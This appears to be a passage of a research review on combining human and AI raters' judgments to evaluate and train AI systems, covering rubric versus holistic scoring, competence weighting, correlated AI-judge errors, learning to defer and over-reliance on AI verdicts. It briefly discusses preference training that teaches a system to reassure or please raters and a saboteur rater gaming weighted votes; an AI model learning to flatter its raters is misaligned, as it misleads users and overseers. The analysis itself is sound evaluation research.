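Voting on the whole releases fewer bad answers but also blocks more good ones. The better choice depends on how much harm each error does and how common bad answers are. If half of 1,000 answers are sound and half have one fault, voting by parts releases about 65 more sound answers than voting on the whole, and about 28 more faulty ones. An overseer should therefore vote on the whole if releasing a faulty answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are faulty, the threshold rises to about 21 times. Voting on the whole suits drug advice, where an error can kill and a user whose answer is blocked can phone a pharmacist. Voting by parts makes more sense for film recommendations,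 where a poor answer does no lasting damage.

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting by parts is usually more accurate than voting on the whole if both kinds of error count equally. Voting on the whole does better when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and few candidates deserve approval. With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, and an even chance that each part is satisfactory, voting on the whole is right 80.9% of the time and voting by parts 80.7%. But some correct rejections happen by luck, as when a rater wrongly faults the dose of an answer that is actually unsafe. Voting by parts always does better if the group must also be right about each part.

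In this example, adding raters makes voting on the whole worse at approving good answers. List explains that a rater who must judge two parts correctly needs to be right on each more than about 70.7% of the time, the square root of one half, to have a better than even chance of recognising a good answer. When raters are less accurate than that, the majority of a larger group is more likely to reject a good answer. With eleven raters who are right about each part 70% of the time, voting on the whole approves a good answer only 47% of the time, while voting by parts approves it 85% of the time. Voting on the whole does lead to fewer wrong approvals: when exactly one part is satisfactory, the eleven raters approve the answer 1.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% if they vote by parts.

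None of this supports a single judge. List includes one only as a baseline, and in the table a single rater releases almost twice as many answers with one fault as three raters voting on the whole. The results support having several people each judge the whole answer, which gives up most of the savings. Supporters of a single judge could reply that the model leaves out the main advantages they claim, because it reduces quality to two yes-or-no questions, with no trade-offs and no unlisted faults. That is a fair objection to using the model against them, but it also means they can't cite it as support.

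Another weakness of voting by parts, which Bovens and Rabinowicz also identify, is that the result can depend on how finely the group divides the question. Suppose an answer counts as safe if it has either a clear warning or a clear referral to a doctor. One rater finds only the warning clear, another only the referral, and the third neither. If they vote on the whole answer, it passes because two of the three judge it safe. If they vote on the warning and the referral separately, each fails by 2 to 1, so the answer fails.

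### Whole and separate scores in marking essays

Experiments with teachers do not clearly favor either holistic or analytic scoring. In Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, two assessors independently scored each undergraduate essay over four years, using holistic guidance for 212 essays and analytic guidance for 62. Each assessor gave every essay both kinds of score, and the two scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than inexperienced ones, which suggests that choosing good raters matters more than choosing a scoring method. However, because the same person gave both scores, assessors may have adjusted one to fit the other, as Sadler describes.

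Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 24 teachers to one of two grading methods. All graded the same four pupils, who had each written four pieces in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers graded each piece as it arrived during the semester and then gave an overall grade. The other eleven received all the pieces at once and gave only an overall grade. Agreement was 66% in the first group and 46% in the second. That favours separate judgments, but agreement doesn't show that the grades were right, and these teachers divided the work by assignment rather than by qualities such as grammar and argument.

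### Whole and separate scores for AI outputs

The strongest recent evidence for overall judgments comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents for 30 legal tasks that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and completeness, so the researchers knew the intended order without asking a judge. Fifty-one practising lawyers scored each document against a rubric written by legal experts on some tasks, and chose the better of two documents on others.

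Overall preferences favoured the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, counting ties as half. When the researchers pooled the judgments on each task and ranked the three quality levels, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooling widens the gap because a slight tendency to pick the better document becomes a reliable majority over many votes. A preference also took less time, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score. The advantage of preferences was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

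The rubrics did badly partly because documents of different quality earned the same points in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. The rule for combining points also caused problems when GPT-5.4 did the judging. GPT-5.4 gave better documents more points for their merits, but penalties cancelled out the difference. Removing the penalties made its rankings much more accurate but had little effect on the lawyers' rankings.

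The lawyers' preferences differed from their rubric scores in two ways. The preferences were judgments of the whole document, and they came from comparing two documents side by side. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these effects by using an AI judge to predict which of two programs people would prefer. The judge was right 60.4% of the time when it chose between the programs as a whole, and 61.8% when it compared them directly on each criterion. Methods that scored each program separately on a list of criteria were right only 47.5% to 50.3% of the time. So at least for code, most of the disadvantage of separate criteria seems to have come from looking at one program at a time.

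In Li and colleagues' full system, an AI judge read the verdicts on the criteria and then made the final choice, with no fixed weights. This is close to having specialists advise and one judge decide. The system reached 66.3%, partly because the researchers added guidance drawn from past human preferences.

Whether dividing a judgment helps can also depend on what the judge divides. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked AI judges whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. On one set of questions, where the incomplete answers gave only half of the reference's content, a single overall verdict was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than checking each claim in the answer. Checking claims can miss an omission because every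 claim in an incomplete answer can be true, as in an ibuprofen answer that leaves out a warning but contains only correct sentences.

When Zhang's judges instead listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered each one, they beat the overall verdict by 12.5 to 21.3 points. That advantage is probably exaggerated, because the check was very close to what the labels measured. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking the answer's own claims was at least as accurate as an overall verdict. A single judge may therefore do better than a list of questions only when the list is poor.

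Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three AI judges apply rubrics to nine sets of outputs that people had already rated. The judges either read the whole rubric at once or considered one criterion at a time, and accuracy differed significantly in only 4 of 27 comparisons. But the judges gave a separate verdict on each criterion in both cases. The result therefore shows that one judge can answer several questions together without much loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a single overall score is as good as separate verdicts.

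Other results favour separate criteria. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges rank 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each response one score out of 10, the two that disagreed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same position. With yes-or-no criteria they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers removed criteria that were unstable or failed to separate the models properly. However, the original rankings were already very similar, and the company behind *Prosa* also makes one of the three judges. Judges can also agree because they share a bias. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on all seven of their sets with graded scales, AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings.

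In training, separate criteria seem to help most when experts write them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares models trained on an AI judge's overall score with models trained on rubrics. On prompts from expert fields, models trained on human-written rubrics did better than those trained on the overall score on all four measures, by 0.8 to 7.8 points. When the AI model that gave the overall scores also wrote the rubrics, the gain was only 0.1 to 2.4 points. On more general prompts, the AI-written rubrics improved three of five measures, left one unchanged and worsened the other. The benefit may therefore have come more from the experts' knowledge than from dividing the judgment.

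### When the more pleasing answer wins

The main objection to overall preferences is that an appealing style can outweigh a serious error. A rater may prefer the warm ibuprofen answer because it is confident and reassuring, even though the blunt one has the better warning. Training on that preference then teaches the system to reassure people.

Yang and colleagues tested one version of this worry. Their better legal documents were usually longer, so the lawyers might have been rewarding length. The researchers regenerated the lower-quality document in each pair to reverse which was longer, and lawyers who had taken part before judged 300 of these pairs. If being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in choosing the better document was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since a thorough legal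 analysis has more to cover. But the 66.9% success rate is weaker evidence of good legal judgment than it first appears. The test also covered only length, so it doesn't show how often lawyers would choose a confident document that gets the law wrong.

An overall verdict also hides which part failed. *SESSE* (2026) explains that when two judges make different overall choices, those choices don't show where they disagree. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) makes the same point about single scores, but adds that dividing a judgment can make it harder to notice what an answer leaves out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.3% of overall preferences. Agreement between AI judges and people was 78% to 84% on whether an answer met the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether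 its execution was clear. A developer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the judges were unreliable about clarity.

A preference between two answers also doesn't show whether either is good enough to release. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers by quality. If both ibuprofen answers lacked a warning about blood thinners, a rater could still prefer one, and that preference would not reveal that neither was safe to send.

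## The view that every rater should count, weighted by competence

Supporters of weighting would count every rater's vote on every sub-question, weighted by the rater's competence on it. A pharmacist's vote might count for a lot on the dose and for little on the tone. An editor who is right about doses 60% of the time still knows something about them, and letting a specialist alone decide the dose, or a single judge decide everything, wastes that knowledge.

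How much more should a better rater count? If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the rater's competence on that sub-question. A "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by 9. A "yes" from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up its weighted votes. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who does worse gets a negative weight, which turns a "yes" into evidence for "no". Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types*, credit this rule to Nitzan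 and Paroush.

| | Pharmacist | Doctor | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence on the dose | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Weight on the dose | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Competence on the tone | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Weight on the tone | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

On the dose, the doctor and the editor have a combined weight of 0.81, which is less than the pharmacist's, so the pharmacist's judgment always decides the result. The group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a simple majority in the earlier example. On the tone, any two raters outweigh the third, so the weighted vote gives the same results as a simple majority. It is right 78.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the editor alone.

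Weighting therefore gives a rater decisive authority when that rater is far better than the others, and otherwise divides authority among them. The lead can be smaller than the pharmacist's. With two colleagues at 60%, anyone who is right more than 69.2% of the time always prevails. The lead needed grows with the number of colleagues, and six at 60% who all disagreed with the pharmacist would win by 2.43 to 2.20.

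With three raters, small errors in the weights often don't change the result, because it depends only on whether one rater outweighs the other two. Large errors reduce accuracy more when they withhold decisive authority from a rater who should have it than when they give it to one who shouldn't. Using a simple majority for the dose lowers accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, whereas wrongly giving the editor decisive authority over the tone lowers it by 3.5.

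### Estimating competence without an answer key

To set the weights, someone must know how competent each rater is. The obvious way to find out is to test raters on questions with known answers, but often there are none. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene met this problem in patient records, which contain errors even though nobody knows the patient's true response. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate the answers and the error rates together:

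1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against those guesses.
3. Use the scores to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full method keeps a table for each rater, showing how often they give each possible answer when a particular answer is correct. This distinguishes a rater who approves nearly everything from one who rejects nearly everything. Many later researchers use a simpler version with a single reliability score for each rater.

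Suppose the three raters check a large batch of doses, half of them correct, with the competences in the table. The pharmacist agrees with each colleague 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the colleagues agree with each other 52% of the time. Scoring everyone against the majority vote puts the pharmacist at 82% and each colleague at 76%. This overstates the colleagues' competence, because they sometimes form the majority when both are wrong. Repeating the steps brings the estimates to 90%, 60% and 60%, but only after many rounds. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

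Mandal and colleagues use a quicker formula from Bonald and Combes, which shows more directly how agreement can reveal competence. For each pair of raters, let c be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. Then, for the pharmacist,

2p − 1 = √(c with doctor × c with editor / c between doctor and editor) = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

which gives p = 0.9. The pharmacist scores well because each colleague agrees with the pharmacist more often than with the other colleague. However, the same rates of agreement would also occur if the pharmacist were right 10% of the time and the colleagues 40%. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the method has to assume that raters are generally better than chance.

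### When skill depends on the question

Crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks online for pay, gave researchers large sets of answers on which to improve this method. Their first concern was that some questions are harder than others. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, made the chance of a correct answer depend on both the rater's skill, α, and how easy the item is, β:

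P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 98% of the time on an easier item (β = 2) and 62% of the time on a harder one (β = 0.25). A rater with a skill of 0.5 is right 73% of the time on the easier item and 53% on the harder one. On very hard items, all raters are close to guessing.

In a simulation with easy and hard images, this model mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad ones as 25 to 1, but the results only make sense if the ratio was reversed, because a majority of such good raters would almost never be wrong. Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs. Their model agreed with two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs, and the majority vote agreed with them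 on 71.88%. Labelling every smile "social" would have matched the experts on about 64%.

In this model, a more skilled rater is better at everything, so the model cannot represent a pharmacist who judges doses better than an editor but tone worse. Welinder, Branson and colleagues gave each rater several variables, representing competence, expertise and bias, and each image several characteristics in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010). Their model could find groups of raters with different skills and knowledge.

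*Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically* (Shah and Yu, 2018) proposed the d-type specialization model, a simpler account of specialisation that is easier to analyse mathematically. Every question and every rater belongs to one of d types, and nobody knows which. A rater is right with probability p on questions of the matching type and guesses at random on the rest. *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* (Kim and Chung, 2020) replaced the guessing with a probability q of being right, which is lower than p but can be above one half.

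Raters of the same type give themselves away by agreeing more often. If all types are equally common, the probability that two raters agree on a random question is

same type: [p² + (1 − p)²] / d + (d − 1)[q² + (1 − q)²] / d

different types: 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / d + (d − 2)[q² + (1 − q)²] / d

The two rates of agreement differ by 2(p − q)² / d. If there are three types, with p = 90% and q = 60%, two raters of the same type agree 62% of the time and two of different types agree 56% of the time. Detecting a gap this small takes a lot of data. If two raters have answered 100 questions in common, there is a 27% chance that their rate of agreement falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, 59%. With 1,000 questions in common, the chance is below 3%.

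In Kim and Chung's procedure, every rater first answers the same sample of questions. A rater joins a group if they agree with every member at a rate above the midpoint, and otherwise starts a new group. Several raters from each group then answer each remaining question. The procedure treats the group with the most lopsided vote as the matching one, because people who know a subject tend to agree more than people who are guessing. Everyone's votes count, with a weight of 2p − 1 for the matching group and 2q − 1 for the others. These weights minimise an upper limit on the error rate, so they differ somewhat from the log-odds weights.

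Suppose five pharmacists, five doctors and five editors vote on a dose. All the pharmacists accept it, while the doctors and the editors each reject it by 4 to 1. A simple majority rejects the dose by 8 votes to 7. If each pharmacist's vote has a weight of 0.8 and every other vote a weight of 0.2, the pharmacists contribute 4.0 in favour and the other two groups together contribute a net 1.2 against, so the dose is accepted. The method would fail badly if the pharmacists were divided and the doctors all shared a misconception about this drug, because the doctors' unanimity would look like expertise.

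### How many votes weighting saves

Kim and Chung calculate how many votes per question are enough to keep errors below a chosen rate. For three types, p = 90% and an error rate of 1%, their formulas give:

| Competence outside one's own type | Simple majority | Best weights, with all types and competences known |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 votes | 43 votes |
| 60% | 58 votes | 38 votes |
| 80% | 21 votes | 20 votes |

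The case for weighting depends on how much each rater's skill varies between fields. Weighting saves two thirds of the votes when raters know nothing outside their own field, but almost none when they are nearly as good in other fields.

The formulas also give a reason not to ignore everyone except the specialists. Shah and Yu's original procedure used only the matching group's votes. This works well if the other raters are guessing. With many types, a simple majority then needs a number of votes that grows with d², while their procedure needs a number that grows only slightly faster than d. But if the others are even a little better than chance, discarding their votes can mean that the procedure needs roughly d times as many votes as a simple majority. Kim and Chung's weights avoid both problems when there are many types.

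Kim and Chung's guarantee is much less impressive when there are few types. If the procedure has to discover the types, the formula gives about 340 votes per question in the 60% case, compared with 58 for a simple majority. Those numbers are certain to be enough, but fewer may do, and in Kim and Chung's simulations with three types, the procedure beat majority voting. Still, nobody is likely to collect even 38 votes on a single question such as whether an answer about ibuprofen has the right tone.

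Unlike a crowdsourcing company, a developer who divides judgments by sub-question knows whether each question is about the dose or the tone. The developer can therefore compare raters on dose questions alone, where two pharmacists would agree 82% of the time and a pharmacist and an editor 58%. That gap is far easier to detect than the one between 62% and 56%.

### Athletes and films

Kim, Lee and Chung (2021), in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, tested the idea on real people. They paid 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at 400 pictures of athletes each, 100 from each of four sports, and say whether the athlete was over 30. They then sorted the workers by the sport each one seemed to know best:

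| Pictures | Football group | Baseball group | Soccer group | Basketball group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 89% | 47% | 54% | 53% |
| Baseball | 61% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Soccer | 48% | 55% | 90% | 52% |
| Basketball | 53% | 45% | 52% | 95% |

The researchers sorted the workers by their scores on these same pictures, which makes every group look better at its own sport than it is. But someone who guessed on all 400 pictures would score about 55% on their best of the four sports, far below 89%, so real specialisation must explain most of the gap.

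A single reliability score hides this pattern almost completely. Averaged over the four sports, every group is right between 59% and 63% of the time, so a method that gives each worker one weight gives them all similar weights and does little better than a simple majority. Mandal and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which raters are good at one type of question and equally bad at another. They prove that no fixed set of weights makes the error rate approach zero as the group grows, but that separate weights for each type do.

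In a second task, 50 workers judged whether scenes from Netflix productions came from something released after 2018. Knowledge carried over between genres much more than in the first. The science-fiction group was right on 94% of science-fiction scenes, and the action group was right on 81%. Discarding the action group's votes on science fiction would have wasted a lot of information.

Kim and colleagues compared several methods on both sets of answers. Their procedure made fewer errors than majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and the other methods that weren't given the sport or genre of each picture. A version that was given this information did much better still. They show these gains in a graph and give no error rates in the text, but the table can be used to estimate how large the benefit could be. If three workers from each group voted on a football picture and erred independently,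 a majority of all twelve would be right about 78% of the time, while a majority of the three from the football group alone would be right about 97% of the time.

Mandal and colleagues object that two weights are not the best rule when raters within a group also differ in skill. They instead sort the questions into types and estimate every rater's reliability on each type. In their experiments, sorting the questions first improved the results on all but one of the data sets.

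### Weighting AI judges

Researchers now apply the same models to AI judges. For example, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method when at least three AI raters differ in reliability and agree only modestly.

Weighting also works on preferences between two answers. A developer can add a reliability γ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of preferring answer A becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the answers' quality scores. A judge with a γ of zero chooses at random, and one with a high γ nearly always picks the better answer. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses such reliabilities to rank AI models. Weighting the judges reduced the average width of the confidence interval around a model's score from 0.211 to 0.185 in one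 comparison, and from 0.278 to 0.264 in another. The rankings became somewhat more precise, though not necessarily more correct.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, comes closest to dividing a judgment by sub-question. Ahn estimates each AI judge's reliability separately for qualities such as coherence and relevance, and the most reliable judge on one quality can be among the least reliable on another. The method also learns how the qualities correlate, so a summary's coherence scores help estimate its relevance when there are few ratings.

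Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten AI models and compared their combined scores with human ratings. On samples of 50 news summaries, the average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.545 for Ahn's method, 0.518 for a plain average and 0.514 for Dawid and Skene's method. On all 1,600 summaries, the figures were 0.568, 0.543 and 0.561. Ahn's method also led by small margins on dialogue and translation.

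Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain average on small samples because it has too many numbers to estimate. On a five-point scale it needs 20 for each judge, and with 50 summaries it has only 50 ratings from that judge to estimate them from. Ahn's method needs only five, because it uses the fact that a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5. A developer who wants separate weights for every sub-question therefore needs either a simple model or much more data.

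### Errors that raters share

The most serious problem is that the log-odds rule, like Condorcet's theorem, requires raters' errors to be independent, and even perfect estimates of competence would not fix this. If the pharmacist and the doctor nearly always gave the same verdict on tone, their votes together should count for about 0.85, not 1.47, and the editor's 1.10 should outweigh them. So the right weights depend on how the raters' errors overlap as well as on how often each rater errs.

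Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine AI models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main test φ was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could bring the total above about 2.6.

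A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72% of items, but independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy hardly helped, scoring 72.2%, and Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%. On two similar tests the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, though a developer would need an answer key to identify that judge.

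Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies, and a panel with only one judge per company was worth 1.93 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the tests included many items on which people disagreed. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The models are now old, and all the tests were classifications or choices between two answers, so the correlation may differ for newer models or for judgments of long answers.

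Shared errors also distort the estimates of competence. In the earlier batch of doses, the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the two colleagues are each right 60% of the time. If the colleagues consult the same unreliable website and always give the same answer, the pharmacist still agrees with each of them 58% of the time, but they agree with each other 100% of the time. The formula from Bonald and Combes then puts the pharmacist's competence at 58% and the colleagues' at 100%. The group would follow the colleagues every time and be right 60% of the time, instead of the 90% it could have reached by following the pharmacist.

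The votes would not reveal the mistake. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure of uncertainty based on how evenly a panel splits is zero for every unanimous panel, right or wrong. In Kohli's main test, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

### Raters with an agenda, and questions of taste

The models also assume that raters try to answer correctly. Whitehill and colleagues tested a crude form of sabotage by adding artificial raters who tended to give the opposite of the true answer. The majority vote's accuracy fell steeply. Their method gave the saboteurs negative weights, so that each of their answers counted as evidence for the opposite answer, and it lost little accuracy.

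A cleverer saboteur would answer honestly almost all the time. A pharmacist who wanted to promote one drug could judge doses of all other drugs carefully, earn a weight of 2.20, and then approve whatever an AI system said about that one drug. The doctor and the editor could outvote the pharmacist under a simple majority, but not under weights that let the pharmacist always prevail.

Checking raters against known answers guards against some of these failures. Whitehill and colleagues' model lets a developer hold fixed the answers that are known for certain, which improves the other estimates. Checking raters on doses needn't take much work. A pharmacist who gets 90 out of 100 known doses right probably has a true competence between 83% and 94%, and even at 83%, the pharmacist's answer would outweigh those of two colleagues at 60%.

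There may be no known answers to check ratings of tone against. If eight raters out of ten like a warm reply and two find it condescending, the same calculations will score the two as less competent and lower their weights, even if the question was only whether they liked it. The developer may then train the system to please the eight.

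## The view that each item should go to whoever is likelier to be right

In a weighted vote, every rater judges every item. If the pharmacist always prevails on the dose, the doctor and the editor do work that can't change the result. Supporters of routing would give each item only to the rater who is likelier to be right about it, who may differ from item to item. An AI rater may be more reliable than the pharmacist on the standard ibuprofen limit, which appears on thousands of web pages, but less reliable on the limit for someone with kidney disease.

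With two raters, routing gives the same verdicts as a vote weighted by each rater's competence on the item, because the rater with the larger weight always decides the vote. Routing needs only one judgment per item instead of two. With three or more raters, routing removes the chance for several weaker raters to correct a stronger one.

### The rule for handing an item over

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. A model can answer a question itself or hand it to an expert, and it learns which to do from past questions that the expert has answered. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the model and the expert together make the fewest errors if the model hands over item x whenever

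P(expert is right about x) ≥ P(model's best answer to x is right)

The rule can also include a penalty for asking the expert. If that penalty is c, on a scale where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least c. When the pharmacist is 90% likely to be right and the model 70%, asking is worthwhile if its penalty is at most a fifth of the penalty for an error. An older approach, rejection learning, gives every handover the same fixed penalty c, regardless of how good the expert is on that item, so the model answers whenever its confidence is at least 1 − c.

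The system has to estimate these probabilities. The obvious method is to train the model, separately train a predictor of when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. Suppose a small model can learn to answer only one of two kinds of medical question well, and the pharmacist already answers one kind perfectly. The model should concentrate on the other kind, but if it trains on both, it may end up poor at both.

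They therefore train the model to answer and to hand over at the same time, by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among all the options, and training minimises

−log(share for the correct answer) − E × log(share for "ask the expert")

where E is 1 if the expert was right about that example and 0 otherwise. If an answer is correct with probability a and the expert is right with probability e, the ideal shares are a / (1 + e) for the answer and e / (1 + e) for asking. With a = 0.7 and e = 0.9, the shares are 37% and 47%, so the model asks the pharmacist. Whichever of a and e is larger always gets the larger share, so a model that fully minimises this loss follows the best rule.

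With several experts, the system estimates each one's chance of being right and picks the expert with the highest. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, found that with one natural way of training these estimates, an error in one expert's estimate spreads to the others. Treating whether each expert is right as a separate yes-or-no question avoids this in theory, though they found trade-offs in practice. Their method can also choose a group of experts to ask instead of one.

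Experts also have limited time, and there may be few records of each one's past judgments. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) deals with the shortage of records by training one model for the whole team. The model takes the expert's identity as an input, so it can learn what the experts have in common as well as how they differ. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists more recent extensions of the theory to numerical predictions, to several tasks at once, and to inputs designed to mislead the system.

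### Google DeepMind's test on factual accuracy

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a simpler rule that estimates only the AI rater's reliability on each item. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of human raters. They tested the rule on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. An average of 5.5 human raters judged each sentence, all of them online workers not selected for fact-checking skill.

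The AI rater, which searched the web before giving a verdict, was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6%. If one side had to judge everything, it should clearly have been the AI. But the AI did much worse when its confidence was low, and the human majority got worse by less:

| AI rater's confidence | Sentences | AI rater right | Human majority right |
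|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The figures in the middle row follow from the other two rows. The 280 low-confidence sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them. Giving these sentences to people therefore adds about 30 correct verdicts, or 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

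The gain is small because most sentences never reach a person. The AI rater made about 236 errors, but about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so people could not have corrected them. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflated the result a little. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on picking one particular threshold. The AI rater was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old. With a better rater, there might be few sentences that ordinary online workers could judge more accurately than the AI.

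Every rater in this study judged only accuracy, so routing only changed which rater had authority over the accuracy of each item. The result is not evidence for or against giving different raters authority over accuracy, safety and tone. A developer could, however, route each sub-question separately. If the pharmacist proved most likely to be right about every dose, routing would send every dose to the pharmacist, the same assignment as under the specialist view.

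### When help makes raters worse

People who receive only the hardest sentences might benefit from some help. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups. One worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI rater's work. These are three of the results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
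|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and very badly when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI, accepting wrong verdicts on sentences they would often have judged correctly alone. The AI was right about three times in five, so the benefit was about 9 points and the harm about 6.5. The small net gain was not statistically significant.

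Routing makes over-reliance on the AI more harmful. Across all 1,918 sentences, a rater who copied the AI would have been right 87.7% of the time, which is better than most people managed. On the 280 sentences that reached people, copying the AI would have given 60.5%, the same as if the AI had kept them. Showing raters the evidence alone was more useful because they could reason from it without being given a conclusion. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

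Raters relied too much on the AI even though the researchers had warned them that its output could be misleading. Offering to double their pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct didn't reduce this over-reliance. Another group saw AI arguments for both verdicts. These raters didn't rely too much on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of raters with no help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

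Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings with evidence to take majority verdicts. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 74.1% on the same sentences, almost as high as the 75.1% for individuals with evidence.

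By that later round, individuals working alone on all the sentences had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy. Routing still raised accuracy, to 90.3% with unassisted majority verdicts, but evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who tests a form of help on beginners and then leaves it in place may therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

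### Teachers with different fields

Jain and colleagues treated the people in their study as interchangeable. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early formal account of training an AI system on preferences from teachers who are reliable about different things. Like the weighted rankings of AI models described earlier, it adds a reliability, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula, but here β depends on the pair being compared as well as on the teacher. β is high for pairs near the centre of the teacher's field and falls with distance from it. If A is better than B by 2, a teacher with a β of 1 prefers A 88% of the time. Outside the teacher's field, where β might be 0.1, the teacher prefers A 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

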